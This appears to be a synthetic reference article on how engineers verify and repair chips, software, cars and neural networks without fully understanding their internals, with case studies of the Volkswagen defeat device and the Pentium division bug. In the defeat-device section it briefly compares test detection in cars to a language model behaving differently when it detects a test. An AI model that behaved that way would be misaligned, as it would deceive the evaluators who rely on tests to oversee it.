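# How much engineers must understand an artefact's internals to verify and repair it

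## What counts as understanding an artefact's internals?

Engineers routinely test, certify and repair things whose internals they know only in part, such as modern processors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Who can hold 2 billion transistors in his head at once*, a columnist recalls a young engineer who saw nothing remarkable in his prototype chip of more than 2 billion transistors, because other people had designed the cells he used and software did much of the rest. An Intel engineer who worked on one of the Pentium processors told the physicist Michael Nielsen that no one person came close to understanding the whole chip. That is a recollection from a dinner party, but the scale of the work on another Intel processor, the Itanium, suggests the same thing. It involved up to 650 engineers and mask designers and took 4,500 person-years. Chip companies still verify such processors, find their faults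 and sell them.

Engineers can have full access to an artefact's internals without understanding them. Developers of neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems, can read every number inside a network but often cannot say why it errs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training, not the resulting behaviour, and that people cannot easily make sense of the tangle of connections that training produces.

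### Specification, test, fault and repair

A specification is a statement of what an artefact must do. Verification means establishing, by test, analysis or proof, that the artefact meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes this from validation, which means checking whether the specified product is the one the customer needed. If the customer needed to add fractions but the specification covers only whole numbers, a circuit that adds whole numbers correctly passes verification and fails validation. Studying the circuit would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the specification.

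*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into an input, a program, an output and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. The oracle is usually the hard part. In the paper's example, a function that identifies leap years returns "false" for 1900, and checking that answer requires knowing that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, so testers use substitutes: an older version of the program, a second program written independently, or the requirement that the program must not crash. These substitutes miss some bugs. For example, testers who take the program's current behaviour as the standard will catch later changes but miss any bug already present.

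Fault localisation means finding which part of an artefact causes a test to fail. A repair is a change that removes the failure without breaking what worked before. In *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) use the requirement not to break what worked before to find faults as well as to judge fixes. Their tool alters pieces of a faulty program, records which alterations change the outcome of the failing test, and lowers each alteration's score by the share of previously passing tests it breaks. They also say that finding an error is often harder than fixing it.

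Black-box methods use only an artefact's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use internals such as source code, a circuit, weights or internal signals. For AI systems, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "white-box" for the ability to read all of a model's internal numbers and train it further, "grey-box" for partial views, and "outside-the-box" for information about how developers built and deployed the system. All these terms describe an examiner's access and don't specify how much the examiner can understand.

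### Reading a neural network without understanding it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs 6 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −2, the unit produces 3 − 2 = 1. This result, called an activation, feeds the next layer, and the activations of the last layer are the network's answer. To set the weights, a training program starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's answers with the desired ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

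Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could learn about a neural network from complete access to its weights. He trained small image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude every weight as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. Claude did local arithmetic well. It worked out from stored statistics that one network had been trained for about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found a pattern in the last layer that separates the outputs for vehicles from those for animals.

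Then Ahmed rearranged the order of the outputs. The model still found the vehicle group in its new position, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order and got every name in that group wrong, labelling the airplane output as a bird, for example. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed scrambled the weights until the network performed worse than chance, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10. These were mostly single runs with one model, and a reader who could also run the network would have had more evidence. Within those limits, the experiment clearly separates access from understanding, since the model had all the numbers but misjudged what they were for.

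A reader with the right background can understand more of an artefact's internals. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The researchers examined its internals and found that it converted addition into rotation about a circle, using trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it. Park argues that they could decode the network only because they recognised the mathematics.

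The level of description matters too. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. A description of it in terms of quantum fields could be complete and still be useless to someone who wants to know how the gears work. Similarly, a network's weights determine everything it does, but a list of them is too low-level for most questions an engineer would ask.

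### Five levels of internal knowledge

The following scale, devised for this reference, sorts knowledge of an artefact's internals by what an engineer can do with it. The example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255.

- Level 0 is knowledge of inputs and outputs only. A tester feeds in pairs of numbers and compares the results with a trusted calculator. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, few enough to try them all.
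- Level 1 is a general limit on what the inside can be. Suppose the tester learns that the circuit has no memory, so that its output depends only on the present pair. Then 65,536 correct answers establish that the adder meets its specification. Without that fact they do not, because a circuit with memory could add correctly 65,536 times and go wrong on the next sum.
- Level 2 is knowledge of the parts and their connections. The diagram shows eight identical cells in a row. Each adds one binary digit from each number and a carry from the cell before it, outputs one digit of the sum, and passes a carry on. A cell has three inputs and hence eight possible cases, so an engineer who can reach the cells separately needs 8 × 8 = 64 checks, plus a check of the wiring.
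- Level 3 consists of particular facts about internal states that support a proof or locate a fault. A probe might show that the carry wire from the fourth cell to the fifth is stuck at 0. That explains why 15 + 1 gives 0 while 16 + 16 still gives 32: every sum that needs this carry comes out exactly 16 too low.
- Level 4 is a causal account of why the design works. Each binary digit is worth twice its neighbour to the right, so two ones in a column equal a single one in the next column, and the carry wire delivers it. An engineer who knows this can predict the effect of changes that nobody has made yet. The carry may have to pass through all eight cells in turn, which limits the adder's speed, and a circuit that works out the carries in advance could replace the chain and leave every sum as it was.

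The most useful facts at level 3 are often invariants: facts about internal states that hold at the start and that every step preserves. For the adder, let Aₖ and Bₖ be the numbers formed by the last k binary digits of the two inputs, Sₖ the number formed by the last k binary digits of the output, and cₖ the carry at that point. The invariant is

Sₖ + 2ᵏcₖ = Aₖ + Bₖ.

The equation holds at k = 0 because every term is zero. Each cell turns two digits a and b and a carry c into a sum digit s and a new carry c′ such that s + 2c′ = a + b + c. A line of algebra then shows that if the equation holds at k, it also holds at k + 1. At k = 8 the equation is the adder's specification. A proof of the same length works for a 64-bit adder, which has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, far too many to test.

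The levels on this scale don't have to be reached in order. A technician who probes one wire can learn a level 3 fact without seeing the diagram, and a technician who replaces the whole chip has repaired the machine at level 0.

### How engineers arrange to need less

Sixty-four checks can replace 65,536 because the adder's cells do separate jobs. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave a more extreme example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one in about five hundred attempts.

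Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. He described a building whose rooms are well insulated from one another and divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and across the building in days, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon thought that many natural and social systems have this form, and that complex systems without it might largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

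Software engineers create such boundaries on purpose. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that builds an alphabetical index. In the first, the modules followed the processing steps and all shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the others. For example, only the line-storage module contained the details of how characters were stored in memory, and other modules called its functions to get a character. Changing how characters are packed would mean changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Parnas also thought a reader could understand the first version only as a whole, though he called this judgement subjective.

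Parnas's principle, information hiding, makes some ignorance a design goal. An engineer needs to know her own module well, perhaps at level 3 or 4, but can treat neighbouring modules as black boxes with specifications. However, Frank Schirrmeister of the chip-design software company Synopsys said in a panel discussion published by Semiconductor Engineering that many of the hardest-to-find bugs appear only when engineers put the separate blocks together.

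Parnas noted that his two versions might be identical once assembled, because the running form of a program "need only be used for running", and people rely on other representations to change and understand it. A trained neural network comes only in its running form. Nobody divided it into parts with separate jobs or wrote a specification for each, so an engineer who suspects one unit has nothing to check it against. The weights amount to a complete wiring diagram, which is all of level 2, and anyone who runs the network can record any activation. But engineers have no indication of which of these facts matter or when they can stop reading.

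The connections don't suggest natural boundaries either, since a unit in an ordinary network may connect to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers trained networks with far fewer connections and found small groups of units that matched recognisable concepts. These networks were less capable, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The modular arithmetic network had an internal order, and other ordinary networks may have one that nobody has found.

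### Who or what holds the knowledge

How much someone must know about an artefact is a separate question from who, or what, must know it, but writers on the subject often conflate the two. If Anyone Builds It contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the website, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it. This is best read as a claim about the team. It could be true even if no single engineer knew the whole program, just as no single engineer normally knows the whole of a chip's design.

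Some of the knowledge is built into tools. The IEEE Spectrum columnist notes that design software contains rules that many engineers learned over the years and that none of them knows in full. Engineers can rely on the software until they meet a problem it doesn't handle. Schirrmeister remembered a colleague, trained in software, who used a synthesis tool, which turns a written description into a circuit. The colleague complained that the resulting design ran at 100 kilohertz when he needed 10 megahertz. He had written a condition containing a multiplication, and the tool had built the slow circuitry that the multiplication required. Schirrmeister had designed with transistors and saw the cause, whereas his colleague, without that knowledge, could produce the circuit but not diagnose it.

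More recently, AI agents, language models that can search files, edit them and run tests, have also come to hold such knowledge. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave agents suspected fault locations produced by six automated methods. Across 18 combinations of method and model, the share of bugs repaired changed by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and it fell in 17 of them. The agents could mostly find the relevant code themselves. When the researchers supplied a correct description of the bug's cause, agents could repair more bugs than they did with correct locations alone.

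People disagree about whether someone must also understand what the agent did. Park argues that every sophisticated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and that a country then needs people who can trace the failure to first principles. This is a reason to keep such people available, but it does not show that each repair depends on them.

A repair may also work without anyone knowing why. Ahmed describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, directly edited the weights of other networks. By changing 0.016% of the weights in a small language model, it raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Ahmed points out that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding, and that the improvement can be real either way. If it did come from search, the developers and GPT-6 Astra might both be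 unable to explain why the change works, and the evidence for the repair is the network's performance on tests.

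## How much can tests from outside establish?

A tester can try every input pair of an 8-bit adder, but exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for larger circuits. A 64-bit adder or multiplier has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²² years. A million machines testing in parallel would still need about 10¹⁶ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

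Testers try a sample of cases and draw a conclusion about the rest. How much they can conclude depends on what they can assume about the artefact and how people will use it.

### Machines with memory

Many artefacts have memory, and engineers model them as finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. A simple turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. When it is locked, the arm resists a push, and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push turns the arm and locks it again, and the turnstile returns any further coin.

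The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no outside experiment can identify an unknown finite-state machine unless the experimenter knows a limit on its number of states. Correct results so far don't rule out a later fault. For example, a turnstile could count its inputs, behave correctly for the first thousand, and then let everyone through free. A longer experiment doesn't solve this, because a machine with more states can count further.

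A machine needs states to count, however, so a limit on the number of states rules out such machines. Engineers use this fact in conformance testing, which checks a black box against a specification written as a finite-state machine. The classic technique is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed separately in the 1970s. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a black box gives the right outputs for all infinitely many possible input sequences if it passes the W-method's tests and has no more states than the specification.

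*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes how to build the tests. Each one begins with inputs that bring the machine to a chosen state, continues with a sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and ends with inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. Here k is the number of extra states that the black box may have beyond those in the specification. For the turnstile, one coin is enough to reach the unlocked state, and one push reveals the state, because the arm turns only if the turnstile was unlocked. With no extra states, the method comes down to three tests, each from a fresh start:

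- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Together these exercise every possible step between the two states and check where each step leads.

Suppose a faulty turnstile opens free on the third push in a row. It passes all three tests. But it needs two extra states to count the pushes, and with k = 2 the method produces 12 tests. One of them, four pushes in a row, exposes the fault. The number of tests for the turnstile is 3 × 2ᵏ, so allowing for ten extra states takes 3,072 tests and allowing for thirty takes more than three billion. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a general formula of the same form, in which the worst-case amount of testing grows with the cube of the number of states in the specification but exponentially with the number of extra states.

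No method can avoid the exponential growth. Moore's example was a combination lock. Until someone enters the right sequence, a lock that opens on a single sequence behaves exactly like one that never opens, so a tester may have to try every combination. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box.

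That uncertainty can be very large, because even a little memory allows many states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that each additional yes-or-no variable in an implementation can double the number of extra states. A turnstile with one spare byte of memory could have 512 states, 510 more than its specification, and a conclusive test set would need about 10¹⁵⁴ tests. The paper proposes a different limit, which assumes that every state of the implementation lies within a few inputs of a state that standard sequences reach. This allows for many more extra states, but still requires the tester to assume something about the implementation's internals.

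In both versions, the outside tests are conclusive because of knowledge at level 1, a general limit on what the inside can be. Moore's argument shows that the tests can't supply that limit. Someone has to inspect the circuit, count its memory cells or control how the manufacturer builds it, but they don't have to know what any of the states are for.

### How long a clean record must be

The software that flies an airliner has far too much memory for tests of this kind to be conclusive. Statistical testing is meant only to show that the software rarely fails, and it requires no knowledge of the internals.

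Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. When p = 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. If the true failure rate were higher, all n trials would succeed less than about 5% of the time. So n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below about one in 1,000.

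For the most critical systems, the formula requires impractically long tests. The usual requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 340 years. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even meeting it leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. The figure officially excluded software faults, but they saw no good reason to exempt software where engineers treat other risks numerically.

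In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. They found one that works for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly. If a program gets one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can run more than a million years' worth of inputs in 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight-control system, which takes ten or more inputs a second.

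Engineers can also try to extrapolate from the record of debugging, using a statistical model to project how failures become rarer as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program.

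Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Some have tried the same with software, using versions of a program written by separate teams. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers who can't assume independence have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

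Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who starts with no opinion of a program, and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must have been nearly convinced of the million hours beforehand. That conviction would have to come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence was strong enough. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should still allow one chance in twelve that the next system will fall short. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several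 kinds of evidence can increase confidence, but in their analysis not dramatically.

One solution is to make the larger system depend less on the software, for instance by adding a separate safety mechanism. Under draft British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n formula, supporting that figure takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which is practical. Aviation authorities instead accepted evidence about how developers had built and tested the software, including test coverage, and set no numerical failure rate for it.

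Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their basic message was valid but denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts about such tests concern the simulator and the test oracle, since a billion runs without a detected failure are weak evidence if the oracle would have missed the failures. Littlewood and Strigini also distinguished the claim that a program has no relevant faults from the claim that it has a particular failure rate, which safety standards tend to mix. Evidence of careful development can raise the probability of the first claim but does not establish the second.

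### Driverless cars

Outside evidence can accumulate when a product is in wide use and the standard is less extreme. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
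| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records, which the company's researchers adjust for the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. The Waymo figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. The company is analysing its own product, but the crash reports go to federal regulators, and outside researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis.

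The cars' driving record is long enough to settle some questions. At the rate of human drivers, the cars would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death, but they had about three. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, and we can see this without knowing anything about the software.

Deaths alone are too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles could support only the claim that its rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the American average for all driving is a little over one death per 100 million miles.

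The record also applies only to conditions like those in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get little snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Results differ even among Waymo's cities, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles.

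Software updates raise a harder problem, because many versions of the software drove those 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them among versions would weaken the statistics. A new version has no record of its own, and would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before that record alone showed it to be better than human drivers. Anyone who relies on the earlier versions' miles is assuming that the update did no harm, an assumption those miles don't support. Waymo evaluates each new version separately before release and sets out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy.

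### The Volkswagen defeat device

Statistical testing also assumes that an artefact behaves in the test as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road.

Regulators usually measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a published schedule of speeds, such as the American FTP-75, which lasts 31 minutes and simulates an 11-mile urban trip. A fixed schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know in advance exactly what the test will involve. Volkswagen's diesels passed, but repeating the test would not have shown what they emitted on the road.

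In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. They found that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, although both had met the limit on a dynamometer. California's regulators investigated, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing its tests. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

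The road measurements showed that emissions were much higher in use than in the test, but not why. A faulty part, poor calibration or a deliberate trick could have produced the same exhaust. *How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, described the cause in detail using the firmware, the software inside the engine's control unit. Bosch had made the unit and written the code, and Volkswagen set the code's parameters.

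The mechanism depends on one internal variable, which Bosch's documents label an "acoustic condition". The engine runs with the settings that pass the emissions test when the variable is 1, and with different settings for normal driving when it is 0. The variable becomes 1 at the start of a trip if the engine's temperatures and the air pressure are within certain ranges, as they usually are. The firmware then tracks how far the car has travelled at each moment and compares this with stored profiles, many of which closely follow official test schedules. Once the car has departed from every profile, the variable changes to 0.

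The number of profiles in Volkswagen's firmware grew over time, up to ten in some versions. One later profile was loose enough to match ten different official tests, and it might also have matched much ordinary driving. The firmware therefore also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead, since a car tested on rollers doesn't turn corners. In Moore's terms, the cars had a state that the laboratory's sequence of inputs would never reach.

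To find this out, Contag and colleagues needed knowledge at level 3, not a complete account of how the engine software worked. They had to identify one variable, the conditions that set it, and the settings that depended on it. Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts trade online, helped them find these. They then wrote a program to search for the same pattern in 924 versions of the firmware. It took less than two minutes per version on average and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 247 of those, the researchers confirmed that the variable changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, one of the systems that reduce nitrogen oxides. Doing the same with cars on a dynamometer would have taken at least a hundred times as long.

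The researchers still needed outside tests after reading the code. Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, had found the acoustic function in the firmware of his own Volkswagen. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes how he then drove the test cycle and logged data to check that the device really existed in his car. The search program can also miss devices, because it detects only those that compare a trip with stored profiles. In the Fiat 500X, the researchers found a device that relies on a timer, which works because official tests are short.

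Kirill Levchenko, another co-author, said in a UC San Diego news release that dynamometer testing was "just not enough anymore". Developers of language models have a similar worry, because a model, like a car, may behave differently when it detects a test. One response is to make outside tests less predictable. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests alone to find suspicious changes in emission control. Such a method works best when testers know which conditions to vary. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs that exceeded carbon monoxide limits when the air conditioning was on, and official tests kept it off. Testing with it on would have exposed the defeat device, but a tester with no reason to suspect the air conditioning might not have tried that. Reading the firmware is one way to find such a reason.

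## How do engineers verify chips that nobody knows in full?

Chip designers can read their own design, so they don't have to reconstruct it from outside as the Volkswagen researchers did, but nobody reads all of it. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that a company writes only 20–30% of the code for a typical new chip. The rest comes from earlier projects or outside suppliers. So engineers check the design in stages. At each stage they compare one description of the chip with another, which they can do knowing only part of its internals.

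### From specification to silicon

A design starts as a specification in ordinary language, with diagrams of the main blocks. Engineers turn this into register-transfer code, which describes the chip's registers (small memories that hold a value from one clock tick to the next) and the logic that computes their next values. A synthesis tool translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Other tools position the gates and route the wires to produce the layout that the factory prints on silicon.

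| Stage | What engineers compare | Level of internal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Register-transfer code | Simulated outputs with a reference model | 0 for outputs, 2 for coverage, 3 for assertions |
| Netlist | Gates with the register-transfer code | 2, plus level 3 facts that a tool finds |
| Layout | Wires and transistors with the netlist | 2 |
| First samples | The running chip with its specification | Mostly 0 |
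| Every chip made | Its responses with those the netlist predicts | 2, plus internal states read through scan chains |

From the netlist onwards, programs can do much of the work of comparing each description of the chip with the previous one, because both are exact. The register-transfer code is written from a specification that is not exact, so someone has to decide what the specification means. A misreading at that point can go undetected in every later comparison.

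### Simulation, assertions and coverage

Before a chip exists, engineers run its register-transfer code in a simulator. They give the same inputs to a reference model, a simpler program that computes what the chip should do, and a checker reports any difference between their outputs. The reference model is the test oracle. Engineers write rules for legal inputs, such as the permitted range of addresses, and a generator produces millions of random cases within those rules.

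Simulation is too slow to test every input a chip could receive. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report that a typical simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, whereas the chip ran at 2.66 billion. Before manufacture, a large server farm simulated a total of no more than a few minutes of one processor's running time. A single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

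Outputs can also be a poor guide to what went wrong, because a bad internal value may take thousands of cycles to reach an output, or may not reach one during the test. Engineers therefore add assertions, statements about internal signals that the simulator checks on every cycle. A failed assertion shows them where in the design the check failed and on which cycle.

Good assertions are hard to write. Reddi and Tschand, in *Week 13*, a post for a course on chip design, translate "the queue should never overflow" into a formal rule: whenever the queue is full and something tries to write to it, the number of items must equal the queue's capacity. That rule is too weak. If the circuit determines whether the queue is full by checking whether the number of items equals the capacity, the rule is automatically true, even in a circuit that then accepts the write and overflows. A better rule would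 require the number of items to stay at or below the capacity on every cycle, and would use a counter wide enough to show any excess.

Engineers measure coverage to decide when they have simulated enough. Code coverage records which lines and branches of the register-transfer code have run, which signals have changed between 0 and 1, and which states each state machine has visited. Functional coverage records which situations from a list have occurred, such as two simultaneous writes to the same address. Wong and colleagues say that 90% of the test cases are finished quickly, but the remaining 10% can take weeks of specially written tests. The team freezes the code when it has met its coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open.

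According to Kaivola and colleagues, engineers who use this method hope that random tests that reach all the listed situations will also reach most of the interesting ones that nobody thought of. They say the method produces remarkably clean designs. It works less well when the designers are wrong about which situations can occur.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Some of his results were wrong, and he traced the errors to division on his computer's Pentium, then Intel's newest processor. Three different Pentium machines gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one. Nicely found the fault without knowing anything about the circuit, by using the older computers as his test oracle.

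Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so in October he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. Shirriff (2024) recounts in *Intel's $475 million error* that the company's own testers had found the problem in May and considered it trivial. Intel had quietly corrected the design and kept selling the faulty chips. It first offered replacements only to customers who could convince an engineer that they needed accurate division. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

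The Pentium divided numbers using a version of long division in base four. At each step it chose a digit of the answer, which could be negative so that a later digit could correct a slightly wrong earlier one. In base ten, for example, one can start dividing 87 by 3 with 3 as the first digit, which overshoots by 3 because 3 × 30 = 90. Choosing −1 as the second digit corrects this, giving 30 − 1 = 29. Because each digit only had to be close, the chip looked it up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few binary digits of the remainder and of the divisor. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0, an error too large for later digits to correct.

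Five of the 2,048 entries were bad, but only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. A division reaches a bad entry only if the divisor has six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary digits and the remainders also happen to take the wrong values. Edelman gives a new proof of the divisor condition in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*.

Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error from the Pentium's division bug once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every few days. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, shows that the error rate depends heavily on the numbers people divide. A Pentium dividing random numbers without pause would make an error about every 75 minutes. With whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel,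 since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use.

Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out much of the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers. He could tell from the pattern of failures that the chip worked in base four and how it handled carries. He built a simulation that reproduced most of the known errors and predicted much larger ones, such as 4195835/3145727, which the Pentium got wrong by about one part in 16,000. But the errors were not enough to determine every detail of the design. Coe conjectured that the table had six columns, while Intel's published description had sixteen, and Pratt found that the faulty divisions were consistent with both.

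Thirty years after the bug, Shirriff settled such questions by reading the table from the silicon. He removed the metal layers from a chip, used a microscope to record where the table's transistors were, and worked out the table's contents. It had sixteen columns and was missing sixteen entries. Intel had announced only five missing entries, but the other eleven never affect a result.

Shirriff also used the pattern of missing entries to investigate the cause. The gaps follow a mathematical boundary. To save time, the divider adds only the leading digits of the remainder before looking it up, so the lookup can land one row too low. The designers had to shift some boundaries in the table to allow for this and leave others where they were, and Intel shifted one it should have left. Intel had blamed a script that left out a few entries when copying the table. Shirriff suspects that this script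 was the program that generated the table, and that the mistake was in its mathematics.

Shirriff found that Intel had fixed the chip by putting 2 in every unused entry next to that region, not by adding the missing entries, as newspapers had reported. This removed the jagged boundary, so the circuit needed about a third fewer terms. The repair depended on knowing that a division never reaches most of those entries. It also made the chip safe if someone was wrong about which ones.

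Pratt argues that engineers who believe a division can't reach a table entry won't write a test for it or include it in a list of important situations. Random inputs have a better chance of reaching it, because they don't depend on that belief. He also warns that checking a proof by hand builds false confidence, so engineers may see little to gain from having a machine check it too. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, blames the Pentium bug on similar misplaced confidence, saying that the testers trusted the engineers' faulty proof. Shirriff doubts this account because it says that the Pentium's table came from an older chip, which had no such table.

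### Proofs for every input

In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), Bar Kama and Kaivola of Intel date the company's focus on formal verification of arithmetic to the Pentium bug. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every input. Intel first verified all of a processor's floating-point circuits this way in a research project on the Pentium Pro, and made the method part of normal product development with the Pentium 4. By 2021, according to the paper, it had been standard for two decades on the execution units of virtually all Intel Core processors.

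The main technique is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator gives every signal the value 0 or 1, but a symbolic simulator can also give it a formula. If the inputs to an adder cell are the letters a, b and c, a single run produces formulas for the sum and the carry that cover all eight combinations of input values. A program can then compare these formulas with the specification.

Besides 0 and 1, a signal can have the value X, for unknown. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X produces 0, because the unknown input makes no difference. If a result is correct when thousands of other signals are X, it is correct whatever values those signals have. Engineers can therefore leave most of a chip's parts out of a proof without assuming anything about what those parts do.

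For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues used formal verification as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out its calculations, and dropped coverage-driven testing of it. The work took about twenty person-years and covered more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations into which the processor breaks a program. Testers of the full chip caught two bugs in the cluster, and three others got through to the manufactured samples, the fewest for any of the chip's main parts.

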